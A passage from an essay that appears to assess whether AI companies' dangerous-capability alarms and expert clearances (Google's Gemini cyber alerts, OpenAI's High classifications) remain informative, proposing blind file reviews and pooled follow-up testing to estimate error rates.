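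Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all set off Google's cyber alert. So did Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Each time, Google concluded that the model was below the critical level. With the invented costs above, an alarm stops saving money once more than 83% of models set it off (1 − 0.2/1.2). It may still be worth keeping, because it forces the company to make a judgement it could otherwise put off.

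OpenAI's High level seems to be going the other way. *GPT-5.5 Instant* was the first Instant model that the company treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and it later treated even the cheaper GPT-6 models as High in both. These judgements may all be correct. But an official could be blamed for a catastrophe after wrongly clearing a model and gets little credit for rightly clearing one, so it would not be surprising if clearances became rare.

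Google's record is less one-sided than the four cyber decisions suggest. It kept safeguards on the models it cleared, and applied biology safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro even without an alert. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Google at first limited access to Gemini 4 Argon instead of releasing it publicly. That shows some willingness to hold a model back, though a company can do so without finding that the model has reached a critical level.

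To show that the alarm is still useful, a company would need current, capable models that do not set it off. It would also have to give a random sample of those models the full assessment and find that they lack the dangerous ability. Without those assessments, the company could not rule out that the alarm was missing dangerous models.

It is harder to show that the experts use the evidence, because a run of clearances could mean either that the models were safe or that the experts clear every model. An outside body could test the experts by giving them files with the model and company names removed. Some files would describe models with a demonstrated ability, such as Astra in cybersecurity, and others models that passed the alarm test but failed a good direct test. If the experts give the same answer for both kinds of file, they are not using the evidence.

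Follow-up testing would then have to show whether the clearances were right. Google's four cyber clearances are far too few to establish how often such clearances are wrong. Even if none proves wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. At the rate assumed earlier, the twelve companies with published policies would make 144 determinations a year. If experts cleared 50 of those after an alarm and later tests with better elicitation found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 6%. The companies could collect that evidence in about a year, plus the time for the later tests, but only if they pooled their records.
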